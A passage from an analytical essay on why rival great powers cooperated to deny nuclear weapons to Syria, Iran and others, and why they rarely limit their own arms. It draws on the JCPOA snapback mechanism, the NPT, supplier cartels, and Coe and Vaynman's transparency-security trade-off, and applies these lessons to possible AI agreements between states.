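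Russia also insisted that the JCPOA apply only to Iran and set no standard for other countries. The states that disarmed Syria had attached a similar disclaimer to their decision. In both cases, the states involved wanted to avoid creating a general rule that might later affect their own interests. Russia, for example, wanted to export as many reactors as it could and opposed stricter controls under the NPT.

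The six powers kept negotiating together after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, even though the Western powers imposed sanctions on Russia and most other cooperation stopped. That December, a Carnegie Endowment (2014) commentary described the four Western governments as in "tough opposition" to Russia and suggested that Iran was raising its demands as a result. The six still reached an agreement with Iran seven months later.

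### How snapback reversed the veto

The agreement needed a way to punish cheating. The Western powers did not want to lift sanctions that a Russian or Chinese veto could then prevent them from restoring. The solution, known as snapback, became part of Resolution 2231, by which, as the UN (2015) reported, the Security Council unanimously endorsed the JCPOA. It worked like this:

1. A participant that thought another was breaking the agreement could complain to a Joint Commission of Iran, the six powers and the European Union, which had 15 days to settle the matter.
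2. If it failed, the foreign ministers had another 15 days.
3. If they failed too, the participant could notify the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach.
4. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution *keeping the sanctions lifted*.
5. If no such resolution passed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Suppose that France complained and the other fourteen members of the Council all wanted to leave the sanctions off. France could veto the resolution in step 4, and the sanctions would return. Russia could not use its own veto to prevent this, because the sanctions would return without a new resolution. Resolution 2118 on Syria had the opposite default, so Syria would escape punishment if the Council did nothing.

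The permanent members had thus limited their own veto in advance, but on easy terms. The sanctions that could return were ones they had already accepted between 2006 and 2010, and the arrangement was due to end on 18 October 2025. Each of the five also gained the power to restore the sanctions alone, which was very useful to a government that expected to want them back. Russia and China probably gave up more, because they were more likely to want to protect Iran. None of the five could be the target. Snapback shows that great powers can agree to give up control over enforcement against someone else, but it is no evidence that they would do so if they might face the sanctions themselves.

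### The agreement falls apart

The United States was the first to leave the deal. Donald Trump, who had opposed it from the beginning, withdrew in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran's limits were still in force. Resolution 2231 provided for sanctions on Iran to be restored through snapback, but it gave the other participants no comparable way to hold the United States, or any other great power, to its promise to lift them.

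In 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China replied that a state that had left the agreement could not use its procedures, and the Council carried on without restoring sanctions. Snapback was designed to stop any single power from blocking sanctions, but it failed because the other five refused to accept that the United States had triggered it.

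Iran went far beyond the JCPOA's limits. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to IAEA figures in NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained more than 20 times as much uranium-235 as the whole stock the deal allowed. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites to deny it a weapon. The strikes also made it harder to know what Iran still had, because it then stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites, and they have been unable to verify the uranium since.

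In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, less than two months before the option expired. They had never left the agreement, so the objection raised in 2020 did not apply to them. The Council did not pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned on 27 September. Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid and said that all UN sanctions on Iran had ended for good on 18 October.

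The reversed veto worked as designed, and the Western powers restored the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections. But the ordinary veto still applied to decisions about administering them. The restored Resolution 1929 provided for a panel of experts to report on violations. Russia and China had let this panel continue for another year in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2224 (2015)*, adopted a month before the JCPOA. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an American draft to do the same. Eleven members supported the draft, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

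The panel had never started work. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for it in April, and that the sanctions committee had no chair and could do nothing. As the British ambassador said after the vote, the sanctions themselves still bind every UN member, but in practice each government now decides whether to believe that. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), the Russian delegation argued that the Council had finished with Iran's nuclear programme and had no basis to meet about it.

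Russia also had a new reason to dislike the monitoring, because Iran has supplied it with drones for its war in Ukraine. The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said the panel would have exposed forbidden military cooperation between Iran and its partners. She was not a neutral observer, and Russia says its objection is purely legal. But before 2022 Russia was mostly a seller to Iran, and it could slow its deliveries to please the United States. Offending Iran became riskier for Russia once Iran was supplying it with weapons during a war.

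### War and diplomacy in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June a memorandum to end the war. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) says that the memorandum soon collapsed over the strait. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, claims that fighting resumed after 15 days, according to Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'*. By early December there was neither a settlement nor full-scale fighting. The American navy was blockading Iranian ports and escorting tankers, ships were reportedly hitting mines, and Qatar and Pakistan were trying to restart negotiations.

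The war left the nuclear question unsettled. *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Davenport and Rostampour, Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a report of 13 November in which the IAEA noted regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels near Isfahan, where Iran is thought to store its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access to count the material and for information about an enrichment plant in the same complex that its inspectors have never seen. They had been due to visit the plant on the day Israel attacked in June 2025.

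The United States and Iran are not close to a deal. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need one, and told Vice President JD Vance, who had just proposed direct talks to Iran, to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. Three days later an Iranian spokesman denied any recent discussion of nuclear limits, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026). The Russian state outlet also mentions reports of a Qatari and Pakistani plan to cap Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent, the limit Iran accepted in 2015. The United States wants more, and has demanded written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and never resume enrichment. Iran refuses to send the uranium abroad, a position its security chief repeated in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

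Trump nevertheless maintains that the great powers still agree on the goal. When he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that both countries had an interest in keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and that "we both feel that very strongly" (JNS, 2026, *Trump: US, China agree Iran can't have nuclear weapons*). He also said they agreed that AI needs guardrails. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes nothing similar on Iran from Xi, who spoke in general terms about stable relations.

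Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping for talks that Thursday. The three leaders issued a declaration that promised dialogue on "preventing proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration gave no timetable and did not mention the war in Iran.

Trump's claim about China is still plausible. Nephew doubts that either Russia or China wants Iran to have a bomb, and China has reason to fear an arms race in the region that supplies so much of its oil. But agreeing on the goal commits China to very little. Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* reports that two months earlier China's ambassador, Fu Cong, had told the Security Council that American attacks were the "root of the current crisis" and that sanctions would make it worse.

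### Why a common aim was not enough

As with Syria, the powers accepted no limits on their own arsenals at any stage over Iran, yet their cooperation varied. They were divided before 2006, worked together for about a decade and then split again, so sparing their own arsenals was clearly not enough to hold the group together. It may still have been necessary, because it seems very unlikely that the six would have reached a deal if Iran had demanded cuts in their arsenals in return, though nobody can be sure.

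Russia and China joined the sanctions in 2006 because Iran refused to negotiate, and by 2013 both Iran and the United States had leaders who wanted a deal. A later American president decided that the deal was a bad one, and after 2022 Russia needed Iran's help in its war in Ukraine. Russia's earlier seizure of Crimea had not split the six powers, perhaps because Iran had little to offer Russia in that conflict.

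The American withdrawal is the most discouraging part of the story for anyone hoping for limits on AI. The United States had not limited its own weapons, and its main obligation was to keep certain sanctions lifted, yet it abandoned the agreement within three years. It would have to give up more under an agreement that restricted its own technology, and that agreement would also have to survive changes of government.

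However, an AI agreement would give both the United States and China a reason to stay in that the United States never had with Iran. When the United States left the Iran deal, Iran could do little in response except break its own limits, which eventually exposed it to bombing. If the United States left an AI agreement, China could resume the work that the United States wanted it to stop, and the United States could not easily bomb it into stopping again.

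## Why did rival superpowers cooperate to keep nuclear weapons from others?

From the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, while each kept thousands of its own ready to use against the other. This suggests that the cooperation over Syria and Iran was part of a wider pattern. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) offers a theory of why the superpowers cooperated. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because, as a reviewer explains in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and pursued it at the expense of certain other states.

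Coe and Vaynman think the two popular explanations of the NPT are both incomplete. One treats it as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers imposed an unequal rule on everyone else. The other treats it as a grand bargain, in which the rest of the world gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman argue that most states comply voluntarily, because they would rather live without the bomb than in a world where everyone has it. But a few want the bomb anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them.

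In this arrangement, coercion and voluntary compliance depend on each other. Even a superpower can't keep up severe pressure on dozens of governments at once, so it can enforce the rule only if most states comply without being forced. Those states comply partly because they expect their neighbours to stay without the bomb too. They would have less reason to expect that if the holdouts could defy the rule without consequences.

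### Why each superpower needed the other

In the 1950s, the American government seriously considered letting some allies have nuclear weapons. In a roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) on *Stopping the Bomb*, a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, Coe explains why arming friends while stopping enemies would have failed. If the United States had let its friends build nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same. Neither superpower would have gained much advantage over the other, and both would have lost influence over allies that no longer needed their protection.

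For example, suppose a superpower that arms an ally gains 3 points of strength at its rival's expense but loses 1 point of influence over the ally. (These numbers are invented, and Coe and Vaynman's model is more elaborate.) If only the United States does it, it gains 2 points overall and the Soviet Union loses 3. If both do it, the gains in strength cancel out and each is 1 point worse off than if neither had. Going first is therefore tempting, but two later rounds in which both arm allies would cancel the early 2-point gain.

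American officials reasoned much the same way. John F. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with a bomb, and later administrations feared that a South Korean bomb would bring Soviet or Chinese weapons to North Korea. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Lyndon Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric to review American policy. According to Coe, the committee recognised that the United States could stop the spread of nuclear weapons only with Soviet help.

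Coe and Vaynman also tested their theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the NPT or broke it, and they report that the reactions support the theory's predictions. According to Coe's later summary of one finding, the United States opposed proliferation by every state after the mid-1960s, including those it merely suspected of interest in the bomb. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because a government can oppose something without doing much about it. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the system substantially reduced proliferation contradicts earlier studies.

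Miller gives the Soviet Union a much smaller role. He argues that the Chinese test and then India's in 1974 convinced American officials that each new nuclear state would tempt others to follow, so exceptions for allies would get out of control. He credits American sanctions with much of the success. Sanctions stopped an existing weapons programme in only 3 of 22 cases, but the threat of them deterred other countries from starting one. Coe replies that the United States went on stopping most countries even after six others had the bomb. This suggests that the domino effect was modest and that the United States could have managed exceptions for a few friends if the Soviet Union had not responded in kind.

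These explanations may apply to different countries. Miller finds that sanctions work best on states that depend on the United States for trade, aid or troops, which helps explain why Taiwan and South Korea gave up their programmes. American sanctions alone had less effect on Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, because they had less to lose. If Miller is right, the United States could restrain its allies alone but needed other great powers' help with everyone else.

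### What happens when suppliers compete

Most countries that built a bomb bought some of the technology abroad. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that the number of nuclear states depends largely on how strongly suppliers compete. A buyer with several possible suppliers can use their competition to get lower prices, better equipment and weaker inspections.

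The great powers can prevent this by organising the suppliers into a cartel. Its members agree not to sell the most dangerous technology, plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and to require the same inspections on whatever they do sell. A buyer then can't get better terms elsewhere unless a supplier stays outside the cartel.

India in the 1950s shows how much a buyer could get without such a cartel. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, negotiated with France, Britain, Canada and both superpowers. France offered to build a research reactor. The British feared they were falling behind the French and the Americans, so in 1955 they supplied the design for a better one on easier terms. That July Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow while the Americans were arranging to build a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later made sure the Americans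 knew what the Soviet Union was offering. According to Gheorghe, each superpower wanted to supply India partly because it feared the other would do too little to keep India from building a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test with a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology.

The test persuaded the superpowers to change course. In 1975 they began to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a cartel of exporting countries. Gheorghe compares three periods:

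| Period | Relations between the great powers | Controls on nuclear sales | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two superpowers, intense rivalry | Weak | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Two superpowers, milder rivalry | Strong | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One superpower | Very strong | 1, while South Africa disarmed |

This fits her theory, but the totals exaggerate the cartel's effect. The first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, whose cartel could not have stopped them from building their own first bombs. Without those two, the rate was about 1.7 new nuclear states a decade in the first period, 1.3 in the second and 0.4 in the third. So the rate was only slightly lower in the cartel's first sixteen years than in the period before, and with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

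The fall in the number of countries trying to get close to a bomb is better evidence for Gheorghe's theory. She counts twelve countries between 1975 and 1980 that were seeking nuclear weapons or the ability to build them quickly, or already had that ability. By 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still seeking that ability. But the NPT came into force in 1970 and Congress passed tougher sanctions laws later that decade, so it's hard to say how much of the decline the cartel caused.

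Gheorghe expects nuclear weapons to spread faster as power becomes more evenly divided among several countries. More great powers will have more conflicting interests, and in a cartel that decides by unanimity, each of them can block the others. Relations among the powers over Iran since 2018 fit this forecast, although they mostly disagreed about sanctions rather than who could sell Iran reactors.

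### Did the superpowers cooperate for other reasons?

Leopoldo Nuti, a historian at Roma Tre University, agrees that the superpowers colluded but doubts Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why they began. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to the trouble that newly nuclear allies caused. France quarrelled with the United States inside NATO, and China quarrelled with the Soviet Union. Nuti says in Maddux and Macdonald's forum that this explanation neglects the rest of the Cold War.

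He thinks the main cause was strategic parity, meaning that the Soviet Union and the United States could now each strike the other's territory. While Americans felt safe at home, they could share nuclear weapons with allies to strengthen NATO. Once a war in Europe could destroy American cities, it was dangerous to let anyone else help decide when to use nuclear weapons. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made that danger obvious to both governments.

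In Nuti's account, the Soviet government cared mainly about West Germany. He cites the historian Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat had said in the late 1960s that the NPT was directed against West Germany. The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one could lead to a third world war. By the time India tested its device in 1974, West Germany had accepted the treaty. The Soviet Union did not criticise the test, in part because a nuclear-armed India might help to balance China.

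Coe points out that Kennedy began discouraging allies from acquiring nuclear weapons in 1961, after France's first test and before China's. But the United States was becoming vulnerable to Soviet missiles at about the same time, so the timing fits Nuti's explanation too.

If Nuti is right, the superpowers worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons largely because they had already come to fear a war with each other. Most of the mechanism would still hold, because each superpower would have needed the other's restraint. But for rivals in other cases, a shared fear of what they could do to each other may be a more useful starting point than a shared wish to disarm third states.

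### The countries they let through

Several countries got the bomb anyway, some with a great power's help or consent. In the best-known case, the United States tried and failed to prevent an Israeli bomb. Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, then reached an understanding that Israel would neither test its weapons nor announce that it had them. The United States later sought similar arrangements with South Africa and Pakistan. Bell et al. (2023) describe these efforts to keep the three arsenals hidden.

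Miller and the political scientist Or Rabinowitz see such deals as a continuation of non-proliferation policy, because a hidden bomb is less likely than a tested one to make other countries want their own. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the forum, is only partly persuaded. The United States could have refused to sell Israel F-4 fighter aircraft until it joined the NPT, and she suspects the United States would have pressed harder if Israel had been a less valuable partner.

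American policy towards Pakistan changed more abruptly. The United States had been trying to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and Pakistan became the route for American support to the Afghan resistance. Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Carter and then Ronald Reagan sent Pakistan military aid.

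The historian Jayita Sarkar, another contributor to Saunders and colleagues' roundtable, lists further exceptions. In 1966 the Johnson administration decided to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions. Carter issued waivers to keep fuel going to India after Congress tightened the law. In 1979 the United States stayed deliberately silent about an apparent nuclear test in the Indian Ocean, which South Africa had allegedly carried out with Israeli help. Sarkar argues that, with so many exceptions, the policy was universal mainly in intention.

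These countries were mostly useful to one great power against another. Israel and Pakistan helped the United States against the Soviet Union, and India could help the Soviet Union against China. So the rivalry that made collusion necessary also gave each superpower reasons to depart from it. Russia's treatment of Iran after 2022 fits this pattern because Iran had become useful to Russia in its war in Ukraine.

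North Korea is harder to fit into the pattern. It was the only new nuclear state after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal and, on Gheorghe's theory, controls on proliferation should have been strongest. Smuggling networks helped it avoid the regulated market, and American sanctions were a weak threat because it depended on China. China voted for UN sanctions after North Korea's first test in 2006 but kept trading with it, probably because China feared the collapse of the North Korean government more than its bomb. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the existing ones. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, says that both countries undermine sanctions but that they and the United States still have good reason to cooperate.

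Great powers usually prefer that other countries not have the bomb, as assumed in step 1 of the argument, but they often put other goals first.

### What the superpowers gave up for the NPT

The superpowers kept their arsenals under the NPT, but they had to make concessions to get the treaty. The United States had to abandon plans to share nuclear weapons with its allies. In the late 1950s it had placed missiles in Europe and shared control of them with some allies. A congressional committee inspected the bases in 1960 and found that American control over some of the weapons was dangerously weak. The United States then proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships that would carry nuclear missiles and have crews from several NATO countries.

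The Soviet Union objected to any such scheme because it might give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. The United States dropped the fleet in the mid-1960s, and the two governments agreed on the wording of Article I, which bans transferring nuclear weapons or control over them. American weapons could stay in Europe as long as Americans controlled them. The Soviet Union, which had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, accepted the same restriction.

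The superpowers surrendered no weapons, but they did give up a future option, because both lost the right to give their allies nuclear weapons. It is less certain how much the United States minded. If Nuti is correct, nuclear sharing was already becoming too risky for the United States by the time it gave the idea up, much as Obama gave up a strike on Syria that he might never have carried out.

The larger burden may have been the protection that the superpowers offered instead. According to a 2010 Carnegie Endowment history, a country could do without the bomb if it was certain that its superpower ally would defend it against the other superpower. To assure West Germany and South Korea of this, the United States stationed troops there for decades and promised to risk nuclear war on their behalf. It would have wanted to defend its allies anyway, so only part of this burden can be attributed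 to non-proliferation, but it was far greater than the burden of disarming Syria.

### The promise to disarm

The superpowers also promised in Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum, No. 8* (2015), a roundtable on the treaty's origins, describes credible movement in that direction as one of two things the non-nuclear states received for forgoing the bomb. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the rules had to be acceptable to those states while allowing existing arsenals "at least temporarily". In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the inequality has no agreed end date.

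India never accepted this inequality. It already saw IAEA inspections as a way for the haves to keep the have-nots down, and it refused to join the NPT. A more radical criticism is that the treaty makes an unequal order look like a universal good. Hardly anyone objects to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and powerful governments and wealthy funders support the cause. But this consensus draws attention to countries that might build one bomb and away from those that have thousands. On this view, denying weapons to others made the nuclear powers more secure and also made their own arsenals seem normal.

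If other countries comply only because the great powers promised to disarm, then denial depends on self-limitation in the long run, and the argument's central contrast between the two is much weaker. People who believe this argue that nobody could have forced the non-nuclear states to accept the treaty, so the nuclear powers can't expect them to honour a bargain that only one side keeps. The Quincy Institute's brief warns that an arms race between the United States, Russia and China would tempt scores of other countries to arm themselves.

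The opposing view is that countries comply because the treaty makes them safer. Japan, for example, is better off if South Korea has no bomb, whatever the United States does with its own. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations says countries feel safe inside the system largely because of American power, and warns that Donald Trump is tearing down the order that supports it. Bell et al. attribute the success of American non-proliferation policy to the country's military and economic strength and to a domestic consensus that made its commitments credible. They think American leverage is declining. If they are right, doubts about American protection threaten the treaty more than slow progress on disarmament does.

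Scheinman (2021) says in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* that the evidence connecting disarmament steps to particular non-proliferation successes is thin. The history mostly supports him, though as a former American envoy on non-proliferation he might be expected to take this view. The superpowers' arsenals kept growing until the 1980s, but the number of countries interested in the bomb had begun to fall by then. When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, it complained of American threats, not broken promises to disarm.

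That is good evidence against the idea that countries will rush to build bombs if the great powers keep theirs. But a resentful government has milder options, such as refusing stricter inspections or declining to enforce sanctions on another country. These would be hard to detect in a count of nuclear states. They matter because, on Coe and Vaynman's theory, coercing a few holdouts is practical for the great powers only while nearly everyone else cooperates. The promise to disarm may therefore make it easier to keep nuclear weapons from others, even if breaking it would not lead any country to build a bomb.

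## Why is it harder for rivals to limit themselves than to deny weapons to others?

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze their own missiles, but by 1968 they had agreed on the NPT. A worked example, with purely illustrative numbers, can help explain why rivals might manage to deny weapons to others before they limit themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose two great powers want to keep a third state from getting a weapon. Each gains 6 if the state stays unarmed and loses 2, in trade and diplomatic effort, by joining the pressure, so joint denial is worth 4 to each. If one instead sells the state what it wants, the seller gets 1 and the denial fails. Neither is tempted to sell, because 4 is more than 1. But each has to believe that the other will join in, since otherwise it would lose 2 for nothing.

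If the sale is worth 5, each power does better by selling while the other holds back. But if both sell, they compete for the same customer, so each may get less than the 4 it would have got from denial. India's suppliers were in roughly this position in the 1950s.

Now suppose the two powers agree to limit their own weapons. If both comply, each gets 4, as much as it got from joint denial. If both race, each gets 1. But if one makes a secret advance that succeeds, it gets 10 and the other gets −10.

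Let p be the probability that the other side catches the cheat in time to respond, after which both race. (How much time a response takes varies between technologies.) The cheat then expects:

1 × p + 10 × (1 − p) = 10 − 9p

Complying is worth 4, so it pays only if p is at least 2/3. More generally, if a successful secret advance is worth T, p has to be at least (T − 4) / (T − 1):

| Value of a successful secret advance (T) | Lowest p at which complying pays |
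|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 |

Monitors can miss one cheat in three without the agreement failing when the prize is 10, but only about one in 33 when the prize is 100. Anyone who thinks a lead in advanced AI would be decisive is in effect assuming a prize near the bottom of the table, where monitors can miss very few cheats.

The power that keeps its word also risks much more under mutual limits. It loses 10 if its partner successfully cheats on an arms limit, but wastes only 2 if its partner abandons a denial effort. A government can therefore tolerate misjudging its rival over Syria, but not when its own defences are at stake.

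### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the two powers have already settled the terms and benefit equally. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) explains how bargaining over terms can stop talks before they get to inspection. A government that looks eager for limits invites its rival to demand political concessions in return. American officials, for instance, would not want to help Russia win in Ukraine in exchange for a nuclear agreement.

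Weisiger also thinks that the great powers' leaders have not seen the lack of an agreement as very harmful, because they have not been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. In the example, if leaders believe that racing is worth 3 to them instead of 1, the lowest workable p rises from 0.67 to 0.86. If they believe it is worth more than 4, they have no reason to want limits, however good the inspections are.

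The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If monitors wrongly accuse a compliant power 10 per cent of the time, and a race follows, complying is worth only 3.7 and p has to be at least 0.70.

But most importantly, the example leaves out any downside to raising p. If the powers need a p of 0.97, it looks as though they could just send more inspectors.

### Why rivals can't simply inspect each other more closely

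*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms. Arming is expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016), and rivals could often reach the same balance more cheaply by agreement. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret is the usual explanation, but it can't be the whole answer, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect.

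In their model, state A does the monitoring and state B may arm. In each round A offers B a settlement of whatever they are quarrelling about, and B decides whether to work on new weapons. Suppose that A relies on its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible only if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that B's work succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides in arming or conflict. W is what B could get with the new weapons, V is what it gets if A catches and punishes it, k is the cost of the work, and δ is how much the next round counts compared with this one. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. As in the worked example, A needs better detection when B has more to gain from the weapons.

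If A's spies aren't good enough, B can open itself to inspection, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would see any cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so neither side would be militarily worse off for having signed.

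Inspectors who visit a base to check that it has no banned missiles also find out where its defences are weak. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that its rival would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides can't agree.

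The worked example can include a rough version of this. Suppose a power's inspectors catch cheating with probability p, and the power could get 1 + 4p by breaking the agreement and using what the inspectors had learned. Complying is still worth 4, so p can't safely go above 0.75. If a secret advance is worth 10, any p between 0.67 and 0.75 is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. If it is worth more than 13, deterring cheating takes a higher p than either power can safely allow.

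In the article's model, only one side can arm, which is closer to denial than to mutual limits. But Coe and Vaynman's online appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction, but US intelligence could not provide it. Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Inspectors therefore needed to go almost everywhere, including Saddam's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and protected Saddam himself. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people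 plotting a coup.

Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have let the inspectors in and there would have been no war. This is probably too strong, because the United States was helping Saddam's opponents throughout this period and might not have left him alone even with proof that he had disarmed. Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

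Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of it without inspections. Aircraft and soldiers were harder to count, because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription could quickly enlarge an army. France would not accept limits on them without inspections. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it didn't want France to discover how little its promise to defend France against Germany was worth. The United States worried about what Japan might learn from inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

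The superpowers faced the same problem after 1945. They failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the 1970s, a change Coe and Vaynman attribute to better spy satellites. In the 1980s they banned intermediate-range missiles, which were small, mobile and hard for satellites to find, so this agreement needed inspectors. The negotiators eventually settled on close inspection of one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

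This evidence is quite persuasive on why the powers limited some weapons and not others, but weaker on how often the trade-off was decisive. The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but all of them also faced other obstacles to agreement. It's also hard to measure the trade-off separately from the wish for a deal. The Soviet leadership decided in the mid-1980s that inspections would embarrass its generals more than endanger the country, but it may have reached that view partly because it already wanted an agreement.

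### Whose secrets the inspectors see

Iraq differs from the other two cases because the United States was not offering to open its own bases in return. One-sided inspection is normal when great powers deny weapons to others. Inspectors went into Syria and Iran's enrichment plants, but not into Russia or America's enrichment plants. The inspected state bears all the security risk of inspection, while the great powers get the information.

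After the First World War, for example, the Allies supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles closely enough to tell military aircraft from civilian ones, and British and French officials believed this worked. But when Britain had to consider inspections of its own forces, it rejected them.

In the early 1980s the United States had a similar change of mind. It proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time. American officials then thought about what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States, including stealth technology and industrial processes, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal.

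Great powers can demand more from a weaker state because they can threaten it with sanctions or force if it refuses. But threats can only achieve so much, as Iraq showed. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 agreement with Iran gave inspectors thorough access to its reactors and centrifuge plants but not to the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Routine visits to those bases could have revealed targets for the United States to attack in a war. American critics called the gap a weakness, but Iran might not have signed an agreement that closed it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, and other governments are likely to remember that when they are asked to accept inspections, whether or not inspections helped choose the targets in Iran.

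The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that rivals can inspect each other. It helped that chemical weapons had become a specialised activity within armed forces, so inspectors who saw them learned little about the rest of the military. Inspections could reveal more about the chemical industry, and companies pressed for limits on them to protect their trade secrets.

### Dual-use technology and AI

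The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, but technologies vary in how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses (their distinguishability) and in how widely armed forces and the economy use them (their integration). Inspectors have to look more closely to catch cheating when the two uses look alike, and they see more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

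| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

Inspecting a nuclear plant usually reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspectors have to go inside because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but the plant is usually isolated from everything else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no wider concern about their country's defences.

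Missiles and satellites are better tests because their positions changed over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. This separation offers another reason, besides the better satellites that Coe and Vaynman emphasise, why the superpowers could limit missiles in the 1970s but not in 1964.

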